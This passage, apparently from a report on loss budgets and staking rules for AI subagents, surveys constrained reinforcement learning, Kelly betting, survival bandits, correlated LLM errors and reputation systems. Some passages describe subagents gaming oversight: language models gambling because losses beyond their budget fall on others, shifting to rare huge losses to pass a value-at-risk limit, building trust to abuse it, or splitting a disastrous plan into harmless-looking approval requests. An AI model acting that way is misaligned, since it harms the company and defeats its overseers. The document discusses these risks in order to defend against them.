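A run can be unsafe even when it has money left. Suppose the agent has $3,000 left and can sign a supplier contract that costs $500 now and at least $4,000 to leave. The first payment fits the budget, but once the agent has signed, nothing it does can keep the total within the limit. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, call such a state unrecoverable. Their method estimates the lowest cost of continuing the run after each action, and permits the action only if the remaining budget covers that cost.

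This works exactly if every action has a predictable result, but it is much weaker when chance is involved. Suppose the agent has $1,000 left and considers an action that half the time leads to an unavoidable $2,000 cost and otherwise costs nothing. The expected cost is $1,000, so the action passes the test, but after bad luck the agent is $1,000 short. Brahmanage and Kumar deal with this by adjusting the tracked budget after each result. In this example, it would become $2,000 after bad luck and zero after good luck. For an overseer, the first adjustment amounts to raising the loss budget because something went wrong. The average total cost stays within the limit, but the total in a single run can exceed it.

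In tests on 38 benchmark tasks in three groups, the method's average losses were 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit. It learns entirely from existing records, so it causes no losses during training, but a company with a new subagent rarely has such records. The method was also applied to ship navigation in the Singapore Strait, where years of traffic data exist and experiments with real ships would be unacceptable.

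#### Enforcing the budget while the system runs

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) adds an outside check on a learned policy's actions without changing the policy. The check sets a limit for each step by dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left, and lowers that limit when conditions look risky. If the estimated cost of a proposed action exceeds the limit, the check substitutes a safer action. In four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%.

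The guarantee requires accurate cost estimates and a safe enough alternative at every step. It also works better for many small costs than for a few large ones. With $10,000 and 1,000 cases left, the limit would be $10 per case. If the company counted each refund at its worst-case cost, the check would block every $200 refund until only 50 cases remained.

In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) study a learner that must obey a constraint while still learning how the system behaves. The learner also tracks its cumulative violation as part of the state, but the penalty for a further violation is capped. They prove that both regret and total violation grow at most with the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible rate when controlling both. But a run four times as long can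 still have about twice the violation, so the result doesn't guarantee that losses stay within a fixed budget.

These methods also assume that the cost of an action is known by the next step. If the cost took 60 days to become known, the company would still need the accounting rule for open refunds.

### Asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider harms that no later success can make up for. In each round, the agent sees a case and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, if none has happened already. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances:

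**chance of avoiding catastrophe over T rounds = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T**

Adding up results across rounds would hide the danger of a mistake that cannot be undone. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting through each round without one does very well on average, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. If the chance per round is 99.99%, the chance of getting through all 1,000 is 90%.

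Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows. They first prove that this is impossible in general. If there are enough different kinds of case, an agent that asks only occasionally will never see the mentor handle most of them, so it has to guess. In the worst case, its guesses make a catastrophe almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided one.

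Both quantities do go to zero under two main conditions:

- **Similar cases call for similar actions.** If the agent copies what the mentor did in another case, the chance of catastrophe rises by at most a constant times the distance between the two cases.
- **The mentor's policy is learnable.** It belongs to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples. For some families, this also requires that the cases arrive with enough randomness, so that an opponent can't choose each one precisely.

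The algorithm uses each condition to control a different part of the risk. It learns which policies in the family agree with the mentor, which limits how often it acts differently from the mentor. To limit how much harm a single mistake can do, it asks for help whenever a case is too far from every case in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is considering.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of relevant features grows. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for one feature allow about 100,000 questions and one percentage point of extra risk. For ten features, they allow about 720,000 questions and 52 percentage points. Actual performance may be better, but these bounds offer little reassurance to a company whose refund cases differ in dozens of ways.

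The randomness condition is also doubtful if customers are trying to fool the agent. Without it, the theorem requires a stricter kind of learnability, and even simple cut-off rules such as "approve claims below a certain amount" can fail this requirement. Plaut and colleagues show that some families of rules that fail it are still manageable, but they leave the general case open.

The agent also can't learn from this method to be safer than its mentor. If the staff fall for a trick, the agent may learn to fall for it too, and its regret will still be low. The mentor has to answer before the agent acts, so someone must be available whenever an unfamiliar case arrives.

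Plaut and colleagues later extended the approach to Markov decision processes with irreversible actions, where the agent must also earn a high reward. They compare the agent and the mentor from the same starting state. This matters because some earlier definitions of regret measure only how well an agent acts in the states it reaches. An agent whose choice had locked it into low reward would then look perfect, since nothing it did afterwards could change the outcome. Under conditions similar to the earlier paper's, total regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step goes to zero even though the agent is never reset.

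### Pessimism about the unknown

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, ask how an agent could avoid disasters that its designers never thought to list. Their agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold β, say 95%, then follows the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of those models. The agent always hands the decision to a mentor if every policy might earn nothing, and it may also do so if the mentor seems likely to do much better than this worst case.

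For each possible disaster, the proof uses an imaginary model that matches the real world perfectly until the disaster happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence from before the disaster can count against this model. If β is high enough, the model stays on the agent's list, and the agent avoids the disaster or defers to the mentor. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the disaster is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially gave to the model. If w is one in a million, keeping this bound at 1% requires a β of 99.999999%.

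Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor, as in one example where the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin and the agent learns to favour the one with the higher reward.

The agent is a theoretical ideal, because the calculation is intractable for any rich set of models. The performance results don't cover how long the learning takes. The safety result covers only events without a precedent, so once the mentor has caused a particular kind of harm, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't cause the same kind.

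### Which harms can a loss budget cover?

A wrong refund can be irreversible too, since the company may never get the money back. It still belongs in the loss budget because the loss is at most $200, the company can bear it, and the staff can earn that amount again as easily as before. So an overseer should ask whether later gains can make up for a harm, rather than whether anyone can reverse the action.

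For the refund company, the answers might look like this:

| Action | Worst case | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund of up to $200 | $200 | Charge $200 to the budget |
| Delete order records that have a backup out of the agent's reach | The cost of restoring them | Charge that cost |
| Sign a two-year supplier contract | The cost of leaving, possibly above the budget | Require approval first |
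| Send customers' personal data outside the company | Harm to customers that nobody can recall | Prohibit |
| Delete the records and every backup | The end of the business | Prohibit and remove access |

The two rows about deletion show that the company can sometimes change which treatment applies. If it keeps a backup that the agent can't touch, a deletion leads to a repair bill instead of a possible disaster. A contract with a cheap exit clause could also go on the account.

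Worst-case accounting would block some of the dangerous actions without a separate rule, because their charge is larger than the whole budget. Statistical accounting, which charges each action its expected cost, might allow them. Suppose an action has a one in 10,000 chance of destroying a business worth $5 million. Its expected cost is $500, so a $10,000 budget would permit 20 such actions at once. Each time one settled harmlessly, the company would release $500 and the agent could try again. The chance that the business would survive 5,000 attempts is about 61%, and the accounts would show no loss until it failed.

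Some harms don't belong in the budget even if the company could afford to pay for them. When an agent exposes a customer's private data, the company's savings on other refunds don't help that customer. A budget could cover compensation, but the company shouldn't treat the remaining balance as permission to expose more people.

Prior approval makes sense for actions that the company sometimes needs and that a reviewer can judge in advance. The staff then act as the mentor. But Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never choose that series. An agent could ask to change a backup schedule on Monday, free up storage on Wednesday and clean out old records on Friday, and each request might look reasonable by itself. Removing the agent's access to the backups is a safer way to prevent that kind of harm than asking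 staff to approve each step.

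## How large should each stake be?

Within a loss budget, the overseer still has to decide how much to risk on each task. Suppose the shop also lets an agent buy clearance stock. Each lot either sells for twice its cost or proves worthless, and the shop learns which before the agent buys the next one. With a loss budget of $10,000, the agent could spend it all on one lot or start with a $1,000 lot.

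Most of the theory on choosing a stake size comes from gambling. The stake is the amount at risk on one bet, and the bankroll is the money available for betting. Here the bankroll starts equal to the loss budget, then rises with the agent's gains and falls with its losses. The refund account counted only losses.

### Fixed stakes

Suppose each lot succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and p is above one half. Let q be the chance that the agent ever falls one stake below its present position. With probability 1 − p it loses the next bet and is there immediately. Otherwise it is one stake up and has to fall by two, which has probability q². So q = (1 − p) + p × q², and the solution that applies here is q = (1 − p)/p. To lose a bankroll of B stakes, the agent has to fall by one stake B times:

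**chance of ever losing the bankroll = ((1 − p)/p)^B**

Halving the stake squares the chance of ruin. If p is 0.6 and the bankroll is $10,000, the chance of ruin is 13% with stakes of $2,000, 1.7% with stakes of $1,000, and 0.03% with stakes of $500.

The chance of ruin depends heavily on p. With ten stakes, it is 13% if p is 0.55 and 67% if p is 0.51. If p is one half or less, ruin is certain in the long run, and smaller stakes only delay it.

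### Learning with a small bankroll

*The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies a learner that doesn't know the odds. It repeatedly chooses among several options, adds each gain or loss to its bankroll, and must stop for good if the bankroll reaches zero. Unlike a conservative bandit, it may have no baseline option that lets it rebuild its budget. If every option can lose, an unlucky start can end the run whatever the learner chooses.

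Riou and colleagues prove that when ruin is possible, no policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Suppose the company has two purchasing agents and money for only one stake. One agent succeeds with 60% of lots and the other with 40%, but the company doesn't know which is which. It has a 33% chance of surviving indefinitely if it starts with the better agent and keeps using it, but at most a 22% chance if it starts with the worse one, even if it switches right after the first lot.

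Each round with the better agent earns 0.2 stakes on average, so those 11 percentage points reduce average earnings by about 0.022 stakes for every round in the planned run. The total loss is proportional to the length of the run. Any first choice is wrong in one of the two cases, and tossing a coin only spreads the loss over both.

Riou and colleagues therefore aim for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that any policy that earns more for some set of options must earn less for another. Their policy first divides the bankroll equally among the options. It can use an option only until that option has lost its share, so ruin happens only if every option loses its share. If a company has ten stakes, one agent that succeeds 60% of the time and one useless agent, its chance of ruin is 13%, compared with 1.7% if it had known which agent to use.

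However, a good option can lose its share through bad luck and never get another chance. The policy corrects this by restarting with new shares once the bankroll has grown enough. In the paper's main simulation, it started with nine stakes and restarted once it had more than 810.

That simulation had three options and 20,000 rounds. The policy went bankrupt in 4.5% of 200 runs, compared with 10% for ordinary UCB and 30% for a version of Thompson sampling, another standard bandit method. The option with the highest average reward won 50% of the time and lost 40%, which gives a 13% chance of ruin with nine stakes. Another option won 10% of the time and lost 5%, so it earned half as much per round on average, but its chance of ruin was only 0.2%. A learner with little money does better to begin with the safer option.

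Avoiding ruin can also increase earnings, because a bankrupt learner earns nothing more. Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, simulated 500 rounds with eight options. Ordinary UCB survived in 19.5% of runs and ended with an average bankroll of 0.81. A policy that estimated each option's risk of ruin and subtracted a penalty for it survived in 73.6% and ended with 1.84. Making the penalty ten times as large raised survival by one percentage point but reduced the average bankroll to 1.74. Veroutis and Godin designed the test so that ruin was always close, so the benefit would be smaller for a learner with plenty of money.

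### Staking a share of the bankroll

The agent could stake a fixed share f of its bankroll instead of a fixed amount, so that it bets less after losses and more after gains. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly proposed in 1956, sets f to the share that makes the bankroll grow fastest in the long run. Thorp (1997), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, describes it as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm matters because each bet multiplies the bankroll, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

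At even odds, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The average growth per bet is therefore

**p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)**

This is highest when p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives **f = 2p − 1**. If p is 0.6, the agent should stake 20% of its bankroll. Starting with $10,000, it stakes $2,000 first, then $1,600 if it loses or $2,400 if it wins. It never loses its whole bankroll, but the bankroll can become too small to be useful.

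| Stake as a share of the bankroll | Growth per bet if p = 0.6 | Chance of ever halving if p = 0.6 | Growth per bet if p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (twice Kelly) | −0.2% | 100% | −4.5% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 2.0% | at most 50% | about zero |
| 10% (half Kelly) | 1.5% | at most 12% | 0.5% |
| 5.4% | 0.9% | at most 1.1% | 0.4% |

Half Kelly keeps three quarters of the growth and lowers the limit on the chance of halving from 50% to 12%.

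These limits come from a bound in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (Busseti, Ryu and Boyd, 2016). Each bet multiplies the bankroll by a random factor. If that factor raised to the power −λ averages at most 1, the chance that the bankroll ever falls below a fraction α of its starting value is less than α^λ. In this example λ is 1 for full Kelly and about 3 for half Kelly. The true chances are somewhat lower, because the bankroll moves in jumps and usually lands below the halfway mark rather than exactly on it.

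The overseer can also choose the stake based on the risk it will accept. Busseti and colleagues maximise growth subject to a limit such as "at most a 10% chance of ever losing 30% of the starting bankroll". Solving that problem exactly is hard, so they make λ large enough that their bound guarantees the limit. For this limit, λ has to be 6.46, which gives the 5.4% stake in the table.

With only two outcomes, this method amounts to choosing a fraction of the Kelly stake. It can do better than that when there are many bets to combine. In a simulation with 19 risky bets, the Kelly stakes led to a loss of more than 30% in about 40% of runs. The constrained stakes reduced this to 7.3% of runs and kept about two thirds of the growth. Scaling down all the Kelly stakes by the same fraction gave noticeably less growth for the same risk, although the two methods did about equally well in a second test.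 In both tests, the gambler knew the true odds or could sample from them, but an overseer with a new subagent can do neither.

### When the odds are wrong

The last column of the table shows what happens if the company believes p is 0.6 but it is really 0.55. The Kelly stake is then twice what it should be, which eliminates all the growth, and half Kelly happens to be exactly right.

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) gives an approximate formula for even odds and small advantages. If the true probability is 0.5 + δ and the gambler overestimates it by ξ, growth per bet is about 2(δ² − ξ²), so the bankroll shrinks when the overestimate is larger than the real advantage. A gambler who underestimates by that much stakes nothing and loses nothing, so overestimates do more harm.

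An overseer is also more likely to overestimate a subagent than to underestimate it. If it tests several subagents and picks the one that looks best, it will often pick one that was lucky. The same problem appears in Aldous and Bruss's model of an auction, where the bidder who most overvalues the item tends to win and pays too much on average.

Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, built uncertainty about the odds into the choice of stakes. The method that earned the highest returns bet much less than standard Kelly. Aldous and Bruss, by contrast, found it hard to improve on standard Kelly, but their model assumes that the gambler's errors average out to zero. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, protect against bad estimates by adding a financial option to the portfolio.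 To use this method, an overseer would need someone willing to insure the subagent's work on similar terms.

### Floors and drawdown limits

A floor is an amount below which the bankroll should never fall. A simple way to respect it is to make each stake proportional to the cushion, the money above the floor:

**stake = m × (bankroll − floor)**

Suppose the company has $50,000 and sets the floor at $40,000. The cushion equals its loss budget of $10,000. If m is 0.2, the first stake is $2,000, and later stakes shrink towards zero as losses use up the cushion. Investors call this constant-proportion portfolio insurance. They often choose an m above one because a broad portfolio of shares rarely loses all its value before they can sell.

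With a fixed floor, every gain increases the amount the subagent may lose later, whether the gain came from skill or luck. A drawdown limit limits this increase by raising the floor whenever the bankroll reaches a new high. Suppose a bankroll doubles from $10,000 to $20,000 and the company allows a fall of 30%. A fixed floor would stay at $7,000 and leave $13,000 at risk, but a moving floor would rise to $14,000 and leave $6,000 at risk.

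Sanford Grossman and Zhongquan Zhou showed in 1993 that, if the floor rises with each new peak in the bankroll, staking in proportion to the cushion above it is optimal for long-run growth, assuming the odds are known and prices never jump. Busseti and colleagues measure losses only from the starting bankroll, so their constraint would allow a subagent to triple its money and then lose all the gains.

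A floor fails if the company can lose more than its cushion before anyone can react. With a cushion of $10,000 and m equal to four, the company has $40,000 invested. A sudden 30% loss would be $12,000, leaving the company $2,000 below the floor. If a stake can be lost entirely, m has to be one or less. The accounting rule for refunds sets m to one and counts all open refunds together as a single stake. If the subagent can also cause damage beyond the stake, such as deleting a database, no value of m protects the floor.

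The Kelly rule has the same problem when results are delayed, because it assumes that each bet settles before the next one is placed. An agent that places five stakes of 20% at once risks its whole bankroll. The danger is greatest if one event can make them all fail, and this shared risk also matters when dividing a budget among several subagents.

Riou and colleagues consider losses that vary in size but never exceed one unit. To keep a single loss from overshooting an option's share, their policy stops exploring that option as soon as less than one unit of the share remains.

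A subagent may even have a reason to risk falling below the floor. If the company stops it at zero and pays for any further damage, the subagent keeps the chance of a large gain but bears only part of a large loss. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent maximising its own total will gamble like this when it has little money and few rounds left. With many rounds left, a small budget makes it cautious instead, because running out of money would end its chance to earn more.

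They tested this by giving language models a budget of $1 in a three-round game. In each round, the model chose between a coin that always paid $1 and one that won or lost $10 with equal probability. If losses beyond the budget don't count, starting with the risky coin gives an expected final budget of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for the safe one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 all chose the risky coin when told to take as much time as they needed. They chose the safe one when the game had ten rounds or when they were asked for a quick answer. These choices matched the theory, but a few illustrative prompts don't measure how often models gamble.

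Penalizing the $10 loss more heavily wouldn't change the agent's choice, because its own loss stops at $1. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest making the safe outcome more rewarding instead. The learner that Sootla and colleagues trained kept receiving penalties after it went over its budget, which gave it an incentive to stay within the budget. An overseer that only switches a subagent off at the limit doesn't create that incentive.

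### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Financial firms often budget for risk by setting a limit on a statistic of the possible losses and choosing stakes that keep it within that limit. One such statistic, value at risk at 99%, is the smallest amount that losses have at most a 1% chance of exceeding. Another, expected shortfall at 99%, is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

The 99% limit described earlier, which permitted about 1,800 open refunds, is a value-at-risk limit. Limiting expected shortfall to the same $10,000 would permit roughly 1,700. The two measures give similar answers here because the total comes from many small losses. They can differ greatly when the main danger is one rare, large loss:

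| Possible loss | Chance | Value at risk (99%) | Expected shortfall (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 in 50 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 200 | $0 | $50,000 |
| $5 million | 1 in 10,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

Value at risk doesn't count losses with a probability below 1%, however large. A subagent could therefore stay within the limit by replacing frequent small losses with rare, very large ones. Expected shortfall counts rare losses but averages them with the other bad cases. Two tasks can therefore have the same expected shortfall even if the worst loss is $100,000 on one and $5 million on the other, and the company might survive only the smaller loss.

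Estimating either measure from a subagent's record makes the problem worse. A record of 300 actions has only a 3% chance of containing a loss that occurs once in 10,000 actions on average. If the record doesn't contain it, both estimates will leave it out. To find such losses, the overseer has to examine what the subagent can access.

### Paying for the first results

All the rules for choosing profitable stakes need odds that the overseer of an unproven subagent doesn't have. Thorp says that a gambler's central problem is to find favourable bets, and an overseer can't yet tell whether a new subagent is one. Busseti and colleagues prove that if no available bet has a positive expected return, the best stake is zero, with or without their risk constraint. A sufficiently cautious estimate of an untested subagent always leads to a stake of zero, which leaves the overseer with the chicken-and-egg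 problem described earlier.

The refund agent shows how severe this is. Suppose each correct refund saves $10 of staff time and each wrong one costs $200. A win then pays only 5% of the stake, and the Kelly rule becomes

**share of the bankroll = (1.05 × chance of a correct refund − 1) ÷ 0.05**

With an error rate of 2%, the rule gives a stake of 58% of the bankroll. At 4% it gives 16%, and above about 4.8% it gives zero. After 50 correct refunds in a row, the upper end of the confidence interval is still 5.8%, so a company that uses that figure as its error rate would stake nothing.

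But if the company uses the observed error rate of zero, the formula gives a stake of everything. *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (2017) defends this result for a bettor whose data contain only wins, citing the maxim "When conditions are right, bet the farm." That would be reckless with a subagent, because an overseer would also expect to see a perfect record before a rare large loss. The same 50 refunds can therefore justify staking everything or nothing, depending on how the company estimates the odds.

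The solution is to treat the first stake as a fixed price for information. The trial doesn't have to be profitable, because the company can also benefit from what it learns. The company sets aside an amount it can afford to lose and doesn't add more to recover losses if the trial goes badly. Riou and colleagues' policy similarly gives each untested option a share of the bankroll without first estimating its odds.

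The company can use the ruin formula to choose the size, after deciding which subagents it wants to keep and how often it will accept losing one of them through bad luck. Suppose it wants to keep a purchasing agent that succeeds with 60% of lots, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting it by mistake. The agent's chance of losing all of B stakes is (2/3)^B, so the company needs to set aside eight stakes to keep that chance below 5%. That costs up to $8,000 with lots of $1,000, or $800 with lots of $100. To keep agents that succeed 55% of the time, it would need 15 stakes. An agent that succeeds half the time or less will eventually lose all its stakes, but one that nearly breaks even can take very long to do so, so the trial also needs an end date.

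The 60-day delay with refunds makes it more practical to fix the number of cases in advance. Suppose the agent is either good, with 2% of refunds wrong, or bad, with 10% wrong. A good agent saves $5.80 per case on average, and a bad one loses $11. If the agent passes the trial, the company will give it 5,000 more cases. A good agent would save $29,000 on those cases.

To pass, the agent must make so few mistakes that the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its error rate is below the break-even point of about 4.8%. The last column assumes a 10% chance that the agent is good, and subtracts the expected losses if it is bad:

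| Refunds in the trial | Mistakes allowed | Chance that a good agent passes | Expected loss in the trial if the agent is bad | Expected net value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0 | 29% | $682 | $180 |
| 98 | 1 | 41% | $1,078 | $270 |
| 131 | 2 | 51% | $1,441 | $260 |

The shortest trial is cheap but rejects most good agents. The trial with 98 refunds is worth the most here, although the differences are small. The longest trial would be best if the agent had a 25% chance of being good, and none of the three would be worth running if that chance were below about 8%.

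The 10% is a guess, but the company uses it only to decide whether to run the trial and for how long. The most it can lose depends on the budget and the $200 cap, not on the guess. It can keep the 98-refund trial within $10,000 by running two batches of 49. If the first batch contains two or more mistakes, the company stops. If it contains one, the $200 already lost and the $9,800 at risk in the second batch add up to $10,000.

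A trial of this size mainly reveals common mistakes. If the agent had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster with each refund, the chance of a disaster during 98 refunds would be only about 1%, and the company would discover the risk only after the disaster had happened.

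## How should a budget be divided among several subagents?

An overseer with several subagents can lose on all of them at once. Suppose the shop's refund agent and purchasing agent each have a loss budget of $10,000. If both do as badly as their budgets allow, the company loses $20,000. To keep the total within $10,000, it has to divide that amount between them:

**sum of the subagents' loss budgets ≤ the overseer's loss budget**

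The rule requires no estimate of how reliable the subagents are or how likely they are to fail together.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) applies the same rule to the resources that agents use up, and describes three ways to divide them. A coordinator can give every agent the same amount if it has no information about the tasks, give more to agents with harder tasks, or let agents request what they need, up to a cap. The coordinator typically holds back 10–15% for unexpected needs. If the shop held back 10% and divided the rest equally among three refund agents, it could give each one $3,000, enough for 15 open refunds.

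In that design, an agent's unused budget returns to a shared pool when the agent finishes. A loss budget has to be held longer, because the results of an agent's refunds may remain unknown for 60 days after it pays the last one. Once those results are known, moving the settled money to another agent raises that agent's budget without changing the overseer's.

A fixed split can leave money idle. If one agent has all 15 of its refunds open and the other two have nothing to do, the company still blocks the busy agent's next refund. A single shared account would avoid this, but one agent could use up the whole budget, and every agent would have to check the account before acting. Zhu and Wang prove that agents that lose contact with each other can all safely keep working only if each has its own reserved amount.

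As with a single refund agent, a lost reply doesn't make it safe to free the money. Suppose two workers may make one payment each. If the coordinator passes the first worker's money to the second too early, they can make three payments in total.

### Why not rely on diversification?

Adding up worst cases can seem wasteful, since two agents will rarely both do as badly as possible. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of losing its whole $10,000 and otherwise loses nothing:

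| Total loss | Independent failures | Perfectly linked failures |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 81% | 90% |
| $10,000 | 18% | 0% |
| $20,000 | 1% | 10% |

The expected loss is $2,000 in both columns. If the failures are independent, a company that accepts a 1% chance of losing more than $10,000 could give each agent the full $10,000 and get twice as much work from the same budget. If the failures are perfectly linked, giving each agent $10,000 creates a 10% chance of losing $20,000.

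Between these extremes, the chance that both agents fail is 1% plus 9% times the correlation between their failures, so a correlation of 0.1 raises it from 1% to 1.9%. The difference grows with more agents. The chance that five agents all fail is one in 100,000 if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they are perfectly correlated, and the loss is $50,000.

AI subagents can share a cause of failure. Two agents that run on the same model may fall for the same trick, and a wrong entry in a price list misleads every agent that reads it, whatever its model. A shared prompt can also link errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when each answer was an independent draw. A link appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt.

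Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies.

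*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These are older models, and a forecasting error is not a financial loss. But if the failures of the two agents in the table had a correlation of 0.77, the chance of both failing would be about 8%.

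Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much such links reduce the benefit of combining several programs. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, then let several programs vote on each answer. Voting among five raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. An earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately by people also often fail on the same inputs.

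*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Voting corrected 36 of the 37 cases where a single model failed on a task about chemical substances. But the failures came from only a few of the seven substances, and in the comparison that showed no overlap, there was a four in seven probability of seeing none by chance alone.

Choosing different vendors doesn't guarantee independence either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same base models, so an overseer has to measure independence, and do so again after every update. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that, among 38 models, those that produced text in similar ways also tended to make the same mistakes. One way to choose models, then, is to pick ones that produce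 text differently.

Most of these studies gave every model the same questions, while the shop's agents handle different cases. The shop therefore can't use their results to estimate how strongly its own losses are linked, and its records will contain few joint failures to learn from. A mix of models is still worth having because it makes a total loss less likely, but it isn't a good reason to let the budgets add up to more than the shop can afford.

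### Letting subagents earn influence

An equal split takes no account of how well each subagent turns out to work. The Influence Limiter, which Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami introduced in 2007, adjusts each participant's share as evidence comes in. They designed it for websites that recommend things such as films or books based on other users' ratings, where an attacker can create many fake accounts to promote an item. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), describe it roughly as follows:

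1. When someone rates an item, the system records how much the rating changes its prediction for a particular user.
2. If that user later rates the item, the system checks whether the change made the prediction better or worse.
3. It adds any improvement to the rater's record and subtracts any harm.
4. It limits the rater's influence on the next item, so that the most harm the rater could do is the value of the record plus c/n.

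Here c is the total damage the site will accept, and n is the number of fake accounts it wants to withstand. A new rater has an empty record, so it can do at most c/n of damage. After that, it can risk only c/n plus what it has earned. Its net damage therefore never exceeds c/n, and n fake accounts together can't do more than c. These limits hold regardless of how many other raters are honest.

Fake accounts matter for AI subagents too, since a seller could offer the same model under a hundred names. If the shop hired agents from an open marketplace and wanted its $10,000 budget to withstand 100 such copies, it would start each newcomer with $100. That isn't enough for one $200 refund, so the shop would have to begin with smaller tasks. If the shop creates all its subagents itself, n is the number it has created.

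The limit applies to net damage, so a subagent that has saved the shop $5,000 could then lose all of that plus its starting amount. It might therefore build up trust in order to abuse it. An overseer that wants to protect past savings would have to cap how much of them counts towards the subagent's record.

This protection also limits honest newcomers, who begin with almost no influence, so the system doesn't use some of their information. Resnick and Sami prove that the total information lost from each honest rater, over all the items that person rates, is at most of order log(n/c).

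A logarithm can arise when good ratings allow an honest rater's influence to double repeatedly. Growing from 1/1,000 to 1 takes about ten doublings, and growing from 1/1,000,000 to 1 takes about twenty. Each honest rater therefore needs about twice as many doublings when the system guards against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand.

In a second paper, Resnick and Sami prove that any system with the same protection must lose information of order log(n/c) from each honest rater in the worst case. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. It takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from a lucky guesser, and until then the system has to restrict both. A system robust against an unlimited number of fake raters would therefore have to ignore honest raters completely.

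The damage bound counts only the immediate change in a prediction, not the harm a rating does later by distorting how the system uses other people's ratings. Similarly, a purchasing subagent could buy faulty stock that leads to many refunds, and its own record would look fine unless the company traced those refunds back to the purchase.

### Starting from trust

A system can also begin by trusting everyone and withdraw trust as evidence comes in. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014, published 2016) considers a community whose members meet in pairs and decide each time whether to deal with each other. In the main example, Alice can do Bob a favour that leaves her worse off by 1 and him better off by slightly more than 1 on average, though his actual benefit is either zero or much larger than that average. If Bob reports that he got nothing, other people can't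 tell whether the favour failed by chance, Alice never did it, or Bob is lying.

The protocol gives every pair of users a probability of interacting, which starts at 100%. After each meeting, a learning algorithm uses the reported payoffs to lower some probabilities and raise others. When favours go in one direction at a time, as with Alice and Bob, the protocol also tracks who owes whom. It gives less weight to the payoffs of users with large debts, which limits how long they can take without giving.

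The guarantee compares any group of honest users with what they would have earned by dealing only with each other from the start. With N users, T meetings and payoffs between −ρ and ρ, the group's expected total falls short of that by at most the order of

**ρ × (N × T²)^(1/3)**

With k meetings per user, each dishonest user adds a loss of order ρ × k^(2/3), however large the community is. Eight times as many meetings allow about four times the loss, so the loss per meeting halves. Christiano also proves that no protocol can reduce the loss per dishonest user below order ρ × k^(1/2), because honest users need enough meetings to distinguish dishonest users from unlucky ones.

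The total loss can therefore keep growing, so the protocol can't replace a fixed loss budget. It is better suited to deciding which subagents should get work, while the accounting rule limits what they can lose. The protocol also handles one meeting at a time and requires each payoff to be known before the next meeting, so an overseer who waits 60 days for results would have to adapt it. Christiano notes that honest users may have an incentive to depart from the protocol.

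### An auction for influence

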